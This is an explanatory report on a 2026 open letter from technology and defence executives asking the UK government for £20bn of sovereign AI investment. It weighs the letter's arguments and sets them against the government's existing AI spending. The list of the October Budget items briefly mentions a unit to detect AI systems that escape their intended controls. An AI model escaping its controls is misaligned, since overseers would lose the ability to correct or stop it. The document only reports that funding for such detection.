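# The September 2026 open letter asking the UK government for £20bn of investment in sovereign AI

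## What the letter asks for and who signed it

In late September 2026, a group of technology and defence executives wrote an open letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asking the government to invest at least £20bn over five years in artificial intelligence under British control. Cosine, a British company that develops AI models and would stand to gain from the investment, coordinated the letter. *Resilience or reliance* (Koopman, 2026), published in the London business newspaper City AM on 28 September, is the earliest coverage.

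The signatories argue that countries with dependable access to computing power and models of their own will be more resilient and influential, while the rest "risk becoming dependent on decisions, infrastructure and operating conditions determined elsewhere". They therefore want ministers to treat AI as "strategic national infrastructure", in the same class as other critical assets. The label matters in practice because governments plan for the failure of a power grid and pay for spare capacity that may sit idle, which they seldom do for office software.

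Knowledge of the letter comes from press reports rather than its text. The second report, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026), appeared on the trade site ITPro on 30 September. Both reporters quote a few sentences and paraphrase the demands, but their quotations differ slightly. The word "determined" in the passage above appears in Koopman's version but not in Woollacott's. The difference is harmless, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact wording of any demand.

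### Basic terms

Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Liz Kendall said in a speech as technology secretary that five companies held 70 per cent of global AI compute, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier. She gave the speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank.

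A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most customers of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic do not have a copy of the model they use. They send requests over the internet to machines run by the developer or a cloud company, either of which can cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with enough compute can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can withhold the next version but cannot switch off copies that customers have already downloaded.

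Sovereign AI broadly means AI that a country can build, run or keep running under its own control, but these are very different undertakings. A British hospital running a downloaded foreign model on servers in Leeds has AI that it can keep running, though nobody in Britain built it. People disagree about whether that counts as sovereign. In *What does Sovereign AI mean in a UK context?* (May 2026), Tom Fowler, a data scientist at Kainos, complained that the phrase was everywhere, "though very few people agree what it actually means". Kainos was one of the firms whose executives signed the letter four months later.

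Kendall made much the same point for the government, saying that each nation has its own interpretation of sovereign AI. For some, she said, it means building the entire AI stack, from chips, data centres and cloud software to models and applications. The House of Lords Library described a similar split over digital sovereignty in general in a briefing for a July 2026 debate. Advocates point to the strategic risk of depending on overseas providers. Others think complete sovereignty is unrealistic and prefer international collaboration and more use of open technologies.

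The word "sovereign" reflects a fear of depending on other countries for AI. British firms had lost access to an American frontier model overnight because of a decision taken abroad. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, a post written after this in the summer of 2026, concluded that if you rent your AI from another country, "someone else holds the off switch".

### The ministers who received it

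Burnham had been prime minister for about two months. Keir Starmer resigned on 22 June, and Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 23 July, reported that Burnham took office that week. They expected him to have difficulty balancing domestic priorities against rising geopolitical tensions. *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), a comment from the London foreign-affairs institute Chatham House published shortly before he took over, suggested that he might be less vocal on technology than Starmer. It urged the next prime minister to strengthen the country's technological sovereignty through national strengths and alliances.

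Of the letter's two addressees, Narayan was more familiar with the subject. He had been minister for AI and online safety under Starmer and kept the AI brief under Burnham. The other addressee had yet to settle his position on it.

According to the House of Lords Library, the UK had never pursued an explicit strategy of digital and technological sovereignty. It had built sovereign capabilities in some areas, including AI, and relied on international collaboration for the rest. Some stakeholders were already asking for a more structured approach across government.

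On the day City AM reported the letter, ministers were talking about AI safety. Koopman notes that the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called the threat from AI "daunting" and said governments could not leave guardrails to corporations. Burnham had promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek common international standards for safe AI. None of that conflicts with the letter, but the signatories were asking for compute, which a government doesn't need to own in order to regulate AI companies.

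### The signatories

The two reports together yield eight organisations:

- Cosine, the AI lab that coordinated the letter
- BT, the telecoms company
- Telefónica Tech, the digital-services arm of the Spanish telecoms group Telefónica
- Leonardo, the Italian defence and aerospace company
- HPE (Hewlett Packard Enterprise), the American maker of servers and supercomputers
- Kainos, an IT services company from Belfast
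- Sopra Steria, a French IT consultancy
- PA Consulting, a consultancy based in London

PA Consulting appears only in Woollacott's list. The full list of signatories is probably longer, since both reporters present these names as examples. Woollacott describes the signatories as executives from defence, financial services and critical national infrastructure firms, but none of the eight named signatories is a bank or insurer. Either some financial firms signed but were not named, or the description loosely refers to the industries that the consultancies serve.

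Membership of an earlier coalition is no evidence that a company signed the letter. In June, Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) announced a group of companies that would help specify the model it was developing, Lumen Sovereign. Members included BT, Leonardo, Telefónica Tech, HSBC, Lloyds Banking Group, NatWest Group, the London Stock Exchange Group, BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK. They had signed a memorandum of understanding about the design of a product, not a request to the Treasury for £20bn.

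Less is known about the individuals who signed than about their firms. Koopman writes of "senior figures" and Woollacott of "executives", but it is unclear who they are and whether they signed for their companies or only for themselves. BT, for example, has taken a public position on sovereign AI if its board approved the letter, but not if a director signed in a personal capacity and named BT only for identification. Named representatives of some of the firms, including Chris Keone, BT's director of group innovation, spoke for the coalition in Cosine's June announcement, but they may not have signed the September letter.

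At least four of the eight organisations belong to groups with headquarters outside Britain, in Spain, Italy, France and the United States. Koopman's phrase "British tech bosses" is accurate enough if it means people who run businesses in Britain. Given this foreign ownership, the signatories can't all mean "British-owned" when they ask for British control, unless they are asking for a programme that would exclude their own employers.

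### The money

The letter's main demand is for investment of "at least £20 billion" over the next five years, according to Woollacott, or "more than £20bn", according to Koopman. Spread evenly over five years, £20bn would be £4bn a year. By comparison, the Sovereign AI Fund, the government unit that has invested in British AI companies since April 2026, started with £500m.

Not all of the £20bn would be direct spending. Woollacott lists three forms the support could take. Public investment is money the state spends itself. A procurement guarantee is a promise to buy a set amount of a product or service once it exists, so the state pays later, and only if the supplier delivers. Co-investment puts public money alongside private money in the same project or firm. The proportions are unclear, and so is whether the private share of a co-investment counts towards the total. A package made up mostly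 of guarantees and matched funding would affect the public finances quite differently from £20bn in grants.

It is also unclear what the £20bn would pay for. According to Woollacott, it should go towards compute, power, data-centre capacity and network infrastructure. Koopman describes a commitment to "sovereign AI infrastructure" within a five-year programme that covers computing power, data centres, energy and government procurement. Both reports mention support for British models as a further proposal, which may be part of the £20bn or additional to it. The difference matters to an AI lab like Cosine, because a programme that spent everything on buildings and chips would help it only indirectly, through cheaper or more plentiful compute.

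The infrastructure would serve government, defence, academia and "strategic industry". The last category is vague and could mean a handful of weapons makers or most of the FTSE 100. How broadly it was defined would largely determine how much capacity the country needed. The letter also asks for power and networks, because a data centre full of chips is unusable without a grid connection and a fast link to its users.

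### The plan and the strategy

The signatories want the government to publish a Sovereign AI Capability Plan within 90 days. The deadline would be Sunday 27 December 2026 if the letter is dated 28 September, or slightly sooner if it is dated earlier.

They also want a ten-year cross-party strategy, to give companies more certainty when they invest. The same argument is made for long-term strategies in energy and defence. A British parliament lasts at most five years, so a ten-year strategy has to survive at least one general election, and an investor deciding whether to build a data centre will want to know what the opposition thinks of it. The £20bn covers only the first five years, so the rest of the strategy has no stated budget.

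Others soon made similar requests. On 19 October, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026) reported that the council, an expert body that advises the prime minister, had warned that the country risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" without urgent action. This warning carries a different kind of weight from the letter because the council is not a supplier bidding for the work. A week later, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026) described industry figures warning the Treasury of dangerous dependence on foreign companies unless the government drew up a comprehensive sovereign strategy.

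### Rules, contracts and models

Several of the demands would cost little in themselves. The signatories ask for changes to planning law and energy policy to help AI firms. They also want public bodies to offer suppliers long-term contracts and to have a fast-track route for buying sovereign AI when a national priority is urgent.

Procurement may matter as much as the £20bn. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a policy brief from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, which has no stake in the contracts, argues that public services default to established technology companies when they adopt AI. Without large early customers, British AI firms struggle to get the revenue and real-world testing they need to grow. Government support that does nothing about demand therefore provides "temporary access to technology rather than lasting capacity". For example, the UK government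 chose Cosine in April 2026 as one of six companies to receive time on national supercomputers, which helps it make a model but not find buyers.

A fast track for sovereign AI needs a test of which products qualify, so the lack of a settled definition becomes a legal problem. Half or more of the named signatories would fail a test based on who owns the supplier. If the test were instead based on where the machines are and who can switch them off, a foreign-owned company with a data centre in Britain might pass, and so might an open-weight model from abroad.

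Koopman reports that the letter calls for backing British models in areas such as cyber security, defence, science and public services. Woollacott describes the request as financial backing for "UK-led model development", which is slightly looser, since a UK-led project can have foreign partners or start from someone else's open weights. Either request could be met without building a British rival to the best general-purpose models. For example, a model that was very good at finding flaws in government software would qualify, and would presumably cost much less.

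The last demand is that critical infrastructure should not rely on a single AI model or technology stack. This does not by itself require British suppliers. An electricity company could meet the demand by using two American models from competing suppliers, although one decision in Washington might remove both. Relying on a single British model would not meet it. If Lumen Sovereign became the only model that a defence ministry or a bank could use for sensitive work, that customer would have replaced a foreign single point of failure with a British one.

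## Why the signatories want the state to pay

The signatories want taxpayers to carry much of the cost of sovereign AI, and press reports give only part of their reasoning. Filled out and put as strongly as possible, it has four steps:

1. AI is becoming as necessary to the country as energy or telecoms. The signatories say as much when they call it national infrastructure.
2. Whoever controls compute and models decides who may use them and on what terms. The signatories say this too, in their warning about decisions taken elsewhere.
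3. Left to themselves, private companies will build too little capacity in Britain, because a company that pays for resilience gets only part of the benefit. This step is a reconstruction. Neither Koopman nor Woollacott attributes it to the signatories, but without it there is no obvious reason why the state should pay rather than the companies.
4. Public contracts and a long-term plan would bring in private money. The signatories say that a ten-year strategy would give investors certainty. The part about contracts is a reconstruction from their request for procurement guarantees.

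### Necessity and control

"AI is now a question of national capability," the signatories write in a passage Woollacott quotes. The comparison with energy and telecoms is older than the letter. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026), on the June launch of Cosine's coalition, makes the same comparison, noting that organisations have spent years reducing their reliance on single energy suppliers and foreign-controlled communications networks.

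British businesses have taken up AI quickly. In June 2026, 35 per cent of those with at least ten employees used some form of it, up from around 12 per cent in 2023, according to Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures cited by Koopman (2026) in *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*. Among companies with more than 250 staff, the figure was 49 per cent. But a business can use AI without needing it. Of the businesses that used it, 45 per cent relied on free software, and a firm that drafts its emails with a free chatbot could manage for a week without the chatbot but not without electricity. The comparison with electricity fits better for a bank that screens payments with AI or a ministry that defends its networks with it.

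The ONS found that only 12 per cent of the businesses using AI had developed it themselves. It also noted that the leading model providers are American, so British companies probably license much of their AI from American firms. Cavanaugh and Singer, who have no product to sell to the British government, argue that the countries hosting the new data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. They estimate that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together have less computing power than one Amazon-Anthropic cluster in Indiana. But they mainly fear that authoritarian states will pull ahead, which is a weaker reason for Britain to worry about depending on the United States.

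### Why companies might build too little

Companies that fear losing access might spend too little on protecting themselves. To use invented figures, suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing its AI supplier, which would cost the bank £100m and its customers and trading partners another £400m. Standby capacity in Britain would cost £5m a year. The bank's expected loss is only £2m a year, so it doesn't buy the standby capacity. But the total expected loss is £10m a year, so the country would be better off if it did. The law firm CMS makes this point more loosely, describing the existing Sovereign AI Fund as tackling problems that markets struggle to fix alone, including computing power.

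This reasoning supports less than the signatories ask for. It applies to spare capacity kept for emergencies, and much less to a data centre whose ordinary customers cover its costs. The state could also close the gap by requiring the bank to hold standby capacity, much as regulators make banks hold capital against losses. The bank and its customers would then pay for it, rather than the taxpayer.

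The evidence that companies are underbuilding is mixed. The University of Bristol counted more than £4bn of public and private commitments to British AI in one week of 2026. The American chip designer AMD pledged up to £2bn over five years, and the cloud company Nebius pledged roughly £1.7bn to expand its British capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027. The signatories could reply that both companies are foreign and that Britain is short of capacity under its own control. Whether companies are underbuilding would then depend on what counts as British control.

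There are also signs of unmet demand for compute. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that more than 200 startups applied to the Sovereign AI Fund in three months, requesting a total of over 67 million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. But the fund pays the whole cost, and people ask for more when something is free, so considerably fewer startups would probably pay the market price.

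### How public contracts might attract private money

A data centre takes years to build and longer to pay for itself, so lenders want to know who will rent it. If a ministry promises to rent half the building for ten years, the developer can borrow against that promise. The same applies to a model developer, which must pay for training before it has anything to sell. The guarantee moves the risk that nobody wants the finished product from the investor to the taxpayer, who may end up paying for outdated chips or a second-rate model.

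British AI firms are short of large early customers. ai@cam's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) argues that when public bodies buy AI from foreign providers instead, they also entrench the dependence that a sovereign AI strategy should reduce. This argument supports the signatories' request for procurement reform better than it supports the £20bn, because ministers could redirect money that departments already spend on software.

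Private investors do sometimes back British AI companies alongside the state. In August 2026 Sovereign AI (2026) announced that it had joined a $450m funding round for CuspAI, a Cambridge company that uses AI to discover new materials. The deal is poor evidence that the state's involvement attracted the other investors, though, since a company able to raise that much might have done so anyway.

### Allies with different demands

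Other people gave Burnham's government similar warnings between July and October, but they wanted different things from it.

While Burnham was waiting to take office, more than 260 founders and technology leaders urged him to back British tech, according to Prolific North's *Andy Burnham urged to 'back British tech'* (2026). They wanted him to unlock investment, especially from pension funds, and to get rid of what they called a "computer says no" attitude to AI among regulators. They also wanted "real procurement spend" and for talented people to stay in government and its AI bodies. The September signatories want procurement reform too, but the founders put more weight on private capital and lighter regulation. Pension funds invest their members' savings, so that part of the plan needs much less money from the Treasury.

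In comments published on 21 September, a week before City AM reported the letter, Mike Bracken told Koopman that Britain risked becoming "dangerously dependent" on a handful of foreign technology companies. Bracken founded the Government Digital Service and led the creation of GOV.UK, the government's website. He said institutions seldom lose sovereignty in a crisis and instead "lose it one reasonable decision at a time". He objects to organisations gradually handing critical systems to outside suppliers, which they can do just as easily with a British supplier. A ministry that moved its contracts from an American cloud company to BT would be less exposed to the US government, but it might understand its own systems no better.

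George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research, comes closer to the signatories' own worry. He used to run the government unit that builds equipment for the spy agencies. "We shouldn't depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control," he told the Guardian in October, in an interview summarised in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026). The US government had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's top models in June, but Williamson mentioned commercial pressures as well as political ones. A developer can also choose to withdraw a product or raise its price.

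Williamson wants Britain to have some AI that it can use without anyone's permission, though his wording would still allow plenty of foreign AI alongside it. He said that his institute could not match the budgets of the big labs but could build smaller, nationally owned models for startups. That plan is far more modest than £20bn of infrastructure, though it may be stricter about ownership. Williamson also has an interest in the matter, because his institute belongs to the coalition behind Cosine's model. The government, the institute's main funder, had demanded that it change direction, and Williamson has made "national resilience" its main focus.

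The signatories' closest ally is UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses. Before the autumn Budget, it urged the chancellor, John Healey, to commit substantial funding to a national sovereign AI strategy. Tim Flagg, its chief executive, warned that Britain could become a "vassal state", dependent on the countries that control AI infrastructure. Koopman reported that Flagg welcomed the government's existing plans and funds but complained that "nothing joins them together". Woollacott (2026) reported in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* that Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point wanted the strategy written into the defence budget.

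UKAI pointed to a recent Google Cloud outage, which it said had affected banks, businesses and courts. The outage is a good reason to avoid relying on a few suppliers, but it gives little reason to worry about foreign control, since British data centres break down too.

In earlier remarks, Flagg sounded more cautious than the September signatories. He argued that Britain should define sovereignty by control and resilience rather than try to compete on scale or become self-sufficient. Compare the Cloud's *UK AI Plans Fall Short Without Backing Home Firms, Warns UKAI* reports that he asked above all for clearer routes for British companies to grow and win contracts, while the country keeps working with foreign partners. A government could do much of that without building data centres.

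### What Cosine stands to gain

Cosine has the most to gain for its size. Alistair Pullen, Yang Li and Sam Stenner founded the company in 2022, and it had raised $8m by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*. The £20bn programme it is asking for is roughly three thousand times that amount.

Cosine already has help from the state. In April it won 500,000 GPU hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which Cosine values at millions of pounds. The Sovereign AI Fund's venture arm also secured an option to take part in the company's next funding round, according to *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026). The government's announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, presents such options as a way for the public to share in the value its compute creates. That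 is fair to taxpayers, but it could make the state a shareholder in a company whose product it is deciding whether to buy. Officials would then have a reason to want Cosine to succeed even if another supplier had a better model.

Cosine is building Lumen Sovereign for much the same customers as the letter describes. It plans to sell the model to defence, finance and public-sector organisations that need to run AI on their own machines, including machines with no internet connection. The fast-track buying route would make those sales easier.

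Cosine lacks firm orders. Its coalition partners have signed memoranda rather than contracts, as The Next Web points out. In July the company was still asking the public, in *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026), which uses the model should prioritise. A procurement guarantee would give it a committed customer.

Pullen says that American coding tools are "legally off the table for a lot of our customers" because of their classified work. Tarre reports that Cosine claims to work with defence contractors and infrastructure operators, including some involved in Britain's nuclear deterrent, but Cosine does not name them. If Pullen is right, Cosine already has a market that its biggest rivals can't easily enter, which weakens the case for subsidising it. Yet private investors have invested only $8m in the company. They may think the market is small, or doubt that Cosine can win it. The signatories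 would presumably call this an example of the underinvestment they want the state to correct.

### What the other signatories sell

Each of the other named firms also sells something the programme might pay for. Nobody has published a list of what the programme would buy, so the right-hand column is inference.

| Signatory | What it sells | What the programme might buy |
|---|---|---|
| BT | Telecoms networks, and AI data centres that it is building with the cloud company Nscale on three BT sites | Network links and data-centre capacity |
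| Telefónica Tech | Cloud and cyber-security services | Secure hosting and support |
| Leonardo | Defence electronics and aircraft | Military systems that use AI |
| HPE | Servers and supercomputers, including Isambard-AI | The machines themselves |
| Kainos | Digital services for public bodies | Software that puts AI into public services |
| Sopra Steria | IT and back-office services for government | Installation and day-to-day running |
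| PA Consulting | Advice to government and defence clients | Planning and programme management |

Of these seven firms, Cosine named only BT, Leonardo and Telefónica Tech as partners in Lumen Sovereign.

Some of these firms would gain from almost any large increase in public spending on AI. HPE can sell servers whichever country's model runs on them, and the consultancies can earn fees from installing American AI as easily as British AI. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that Britain should have its own models.

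Some of the coalition partners are also potential customers. Babcock, a defence contractor that joined in June, said it was looking for sovereign AI tools. Customers also have a financial interest, since a subsidised British supplier would give them a cheaper option, or at least more bargaining power with OpenAI and Anthropic. Pullen promises lower prices than either company.

### How far self-interest counts against the argument

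The signatories could fairly reply that they know more about the problem than most of their critics. A company that installs AI on classified networks learns which products the security rules exclude, and a telecoms company knows how long it takes to connect a new data centre to the grid. A government that ignored its suppliers would plan its infrastructure badly.

A financial motive doesn't make an argument wrong either, and people with no AI to sell have reached similar conclusions. *Unhook the UK economy from Big Tech's cables* (2026), a letter to Burnham from the free-expression group Article 19, calls for a "Tech Sovereignty Strategy" and for the state to use its contracts to build up British and open alternatives. The Council for Science and Technology, whose warning Daws reported, also wants a sovereignty plan. A white paper behind University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing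 national security question for the UK* (2026) treats the possible loss of American models as a threat to critical infrastructure, although it calls sovereign control a complex problem. Kendall had accepted the basic worry while she was technology secretary. She said in April that AI sovereignty for Britain meant "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" in key national priorities, according to The European's *Britain must shape AI future*.

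The signatories' self-interest matters more where ministers have to take their word. Firms that expect to win contracts would probably have signed whether or not Britain needed the programme, so the letter's existence is weak evidence that it does. The independent voices support the diagnosis of dependence, but that does not amount to support for this remedy. The £20bn figure is the signatories' own, and neither Koopman nor Woollacott reports how they arrived at it.

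## What the government has committed and why it goes no further

Before the letter, ministers had promised between £2.9bn and £3.7bn of public money for AI, depending on how much was counted twice. The Budget, a month after the letter, added more than £700m. Neither Burnham nor Narayan appears to have replied publicly to the signatories, so it is unclear whether they have rejected the £20bn or put off a decision. Most of the government's general reasons for spending less come from Liz Kendall, who, under Starmer, set out the policy that Burnham's ministers inherited.

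### Backing a few strengths

Kendall wanted Britain to depend less on others in a few chosen areas and to stay open to foreign technology in the rest. In April she said that AI sovereignty "is not about isolationism or attempting to pull up the drawbridge" (quoted in DIGIT's *Tech Secretary Calls for Decisive Move to Back British Tech*). In June she described the aim as "building the best as well as using the best" (*Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*). She counted the growing British offices of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among the country's successes. All three companies are American or American-owned, so the signatories might find those offices less reassuring.

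She compared her approach to Britain's Olympic programme. The country came 36th in the medals table at Atlanta and second two decades later, after putting most of its money into the sports where it had the best chances. For AI, she named life sciences, hardware and new approaches to foundational models (the large models that other products build on) as the areas to back. This approach means accepting that the country will fall behind in some other areas. In her foreword to the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), Kendall ruled out trying to replicate every part of the global supply chain.

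Specialising protects Britain only if other countries come to need what it makes. Kendall called this being an "indispensable partner". If American companies could not easily do without British chip designs, the US government would have something to lose by cutting Britain off.

Her best example was Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone and a growing number of AI servers. But the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of Arm, and a British minister can't simply tell it to stop serving American customers. The government could threaten to refuse export licences, but the threat is not very believable because carrying it out would do great harm to what Kendall called the country's most valuable company.

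Safety testing gives Britain a different kind of influence. The AI Security Institute, a government body with more than a hundred technical experts, tests new AI systems and studies their risks. Its work helps officials understand foreign models and gives Britain a say in international standards. The institute is probably a poor deterrent, though, because American developers could keep selling their models without its tests.

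Burnham's ministers have kept the policy but talk about it more in terms of factories and jobs. Within days of the change of government, Narayan told the Financial Times that the drive to reindustrialise Britain centred on building AI chips at home, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026). He went further in October, saying in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The signatories could make the same argument, apart from the word "entirely". A government can avoid relying entirely on overseas technology by using a modest amount of British technology, but a programme to keep every critical service running would need much more.

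### The public money

The table lists the main commitments since 2025. Several of them overlap, so the amounts do not add up to a total.

| Announced | Programme | Amount | Period | Purpose | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Compute Roadmap | Up to £2bn | To 2030 | Public research computing, including over £1bn for AI machines and up to £750m for a supercomputer in Edinburgh | Probably covers some or all of the AI supercomputer in the hardware plan |
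| April 2026 | Sovereign AI Fund | £500m | From April 2026 | Investment in British AI firms, plus compute and visas | May include the £100m procurement scheme |
| June 2026 | AI Hardware Plan | £1.1bn | Supercomputer due in 2030 | A £750m AI supercomputer, including £400m of chips, plus research, skills and a venture fund | Probably overlaps with the Compute Roadmap |
| August 2026 | Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme | £100m | First competitions opened on 31 August | Contracts for British startups to develop AI for public services | May be part of the Sovereign AI Fund |
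| October 2026 | Budget package | More than £700m | No single period | Mostly security and safety | Includes £60m for the Sovereign AI Fund |

The main items in the hardware plan total about £1.12bn: £750m for the AI supercomputer, up to £150m for a venture fund, £120m for research and development, £80m for skills and £18m for hardware security. The £750m includes the £400m of chip purchases.

The AI supercomputer will be part of the AI Research Resource, a network of public machines. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) had already promised more than £1bn to expand that network, and some of that money is very likely going to the new machine. But the government's press release for the hardware plan, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, described the £750m as new.

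The Edinburgh supercomputer also costs £750m, but it is a separate machine, mainly for scientific modelling such as climate simulation. Its budget is part of the Compute Roadmap and is additional to the hardware plan.

The four programmes that predate the letter come to about £3.7bn if none of their funding overlaps, or about £2.9bn if the roadmap already covers the whole AI supercomputer and the Sovereign AI Fund covers the procurement scheme. The Budget raises the total to between £3.6bn and £4.4bn, roughly a fifth of what the signatories want. That share slightly overstates the government's commitment to their request, since most of the Budget money is for security rather than computing capacity. However, the signatories' £20bn may include private money, which would narrow the gap.

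Some smaller programmes fall outside these totals. Kendall announced more than £200m in June to help businesses adopt AI. UKRI, the public body that funds research, is putting up to £60m into two university-led laboratories. One will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways to train AI without vast central data centres. Both are attempts to develop good AI without matching American spending on compute.

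### Isambard-AI and the twentyfold expansion

The Sovereign AI Fund gives some of the companies it supports free computing time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Besides Cosine, these companies include Twig, which uses automated laboratories to design microbes, and Odyssey, whose AI learns to predict how the world around it will change, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

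Isambard-AI is large for a public research computer, but small relative to the demand for it. Its chips would supply about 48 million GPU hours a year if they ran continuously. Startups requested 67 million GPU hours from the fund in three months, which would take the whole machine about 17 months to supply, with no time left for universities.

The government plans to expand the AI Research Resource from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. One AI exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second, done at the low precision that AI models use. Low-precision calculations are quicker, so these figures look much higher than the usual ratings for scientific supercomputers.

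A twentyfold increase would transform what British researchers can do, but it would not keep up with the leading AI companies. In the roadmap, the government expected demand for frontier AI compute to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. It also put the hyperscalers' spending commitments for 2025 alone at more than $300bn, and the £2bn roadmap is less than 1 per cent of that.

The expansion alone would not provide what the signatories want for critical infrastructure either. Researchers can queue for time on a shared computer, but a hospital or a power company needs a service that is available at all hours. The government also plans to get part of the new capacity from cloud companies and may ask private partners to operate some of the machines. It promises to keep "strategic control", but renting capacity from an American hyperscaler would leave the UK partly dependent on American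 companies.

The plan for the AI supercomputer includes a small version of one of the signatories' requests. The government has set aside £150m for an advance market commitment, a guarantee to buy chips that meet an agreed technical specification. The commitment covers inference chips, which run AI models after training, and Kendall said it would give startups confidence that they had a buyer. A further £250m will buy other specialised chips as the technology matures.

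British chip companies may not win either contract. The government wants hardware that outperforms the best now available, and it describes British firms as "well placed to compete" rather than reserving the money for them. This fits Kendall's open approach and protects taxpayers from having to buy a poor chip because it is British. A broader guarantee for sovereign AI might not offer that protection.

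### A fund that behaves like an investor

The Sovereign AI Fund works much like a venture capital firm. An independent committee chooses its investments, free from what *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (Kendall, 2026) called political interference. The fund can offer things that private investors can't, such as time on public supercomputers and visa decisions within one working day. It will also pay the legal fees of a startup that wants to become a British company.

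The sovereign fund's first investments included Ineffable Intelligence, which is developing new learning algorithms, and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). The fund had made three equity investments by June, Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, said in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*.

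Ineffable had raised $1.1bn, or roughly £800m, in a single round, which is more than the whole fund has to invest. So the fund can be a useful early backer, but it can't finance a company through the most expensive stages of building a frontier model.

A venture investor also chooses companies differently from someone planning national infrastructure, looking for a few that might grow enormously and expecting others to fail. Someone trying to keep the NHS running if it lost access to American AI would look for dependable suppliers, including those with little prospect of rapid growth. The fund was not set up to do that job, and a larger budget would not change how its committee picks companies.

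The procurement scheme comes closer. It opened with four competitions, on NHS productivity, more efficient computing, AI for defence and the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Small companies often lose public contracts because they lack the turnover, cash or track record of larger rivals. According to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), the scheme offers upfront payments where appropriate and lets winners keep their intellectual property.

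The £100m partly answers the complaint that British AI firms can't find early customers, but it pays them to develop and prove a product, while the signatories want long-term contracts. A startup could finish a successful NHS pilot and still have no hospital committed to buying the product. Narayan himself noted that the state spends billions every year on products and services for health, defence and other areas. Redirecting a small share of that spending would matter more to British firms than the £100m.

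### Who now runs AI policy

Kendall ran AI policy from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Under Burnham, responsibility is more spread out. Narayan holds posts in both the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government, and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave two weeks after the first report of the letter, Narayan (2026) said Burnham had also given him a seat at the cabinet table.

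The signatories addressed their letter to Burnham and Narayan, but Healey, the chancellor, may have more influence over the outcome than either. The Treasury published both the August procurement scheme and the October AI package, and any programme close to £20bn would need its agreement.

The reorganisation could help or hinder the signatories. A Cabinet Office minister is better placed than one in a separate technology department to make the health and defence departments buy British AI. But the signatories want a single plan covering energy, planning, procurement and compute, and no one minister controls all of those. Just before the letter, Giacomelli (2026) argued in *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty* that Britain needed operational control of the AI behind its public services. That goal is narrower than a national computing programme, and perhaps easier for Narayan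 to pursue from the Cabinet Office.

In his October speech, Narayan called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority" and promised to legislate where necessary. A week later, he received the Council for Science and Technology's warning, which called for urgent investment in domestic firms, according to Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*.

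### The Budget of 28 October

Healey's first Budget followed Narayan's order of priorities. He argued in his speech that AI, more than any other field, showed why the state was needed, and Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the package at more than £700m. Its main parts were:

- £165m for biosecurity, including £100m for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £120m for the AI Security Institute
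- £70m for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60m for the Sovereign AI Fund
- £60m for a "National Cyber Shield" that will use AI to improve cyber defences
- £40m for a unit to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls
- £24m for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools

Security and safety account for £479m of the £700m, about two-thirds. The Sovereign AI Fund gets less than a tenth. Healey also promised money for chip design in Edinburgh, a centre in Manchester to develop AI talent and £10m a year for research into how AI will change jobs.

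Some of the security spending may also help British suppliers. The cyber shield, for example, includes a £25m challenge fund for British AI and cyber-security companies. But the biosecurity laboratory shows that ministers are still comfortable with American AI. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply it with up to £200m in credits to use their models, twice what the government is spending on the laboratory. This is a good deal for British scientists as long as the access lasts, but the signatories would presumably ask what the laboratory will do if it ends.

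The Budget should not be read as the government's answer to the letter, because Healey may have settled much of the package before he saw the demands. Departments negotiate a Budget over months, and the signatories published the letter only one month before this one.

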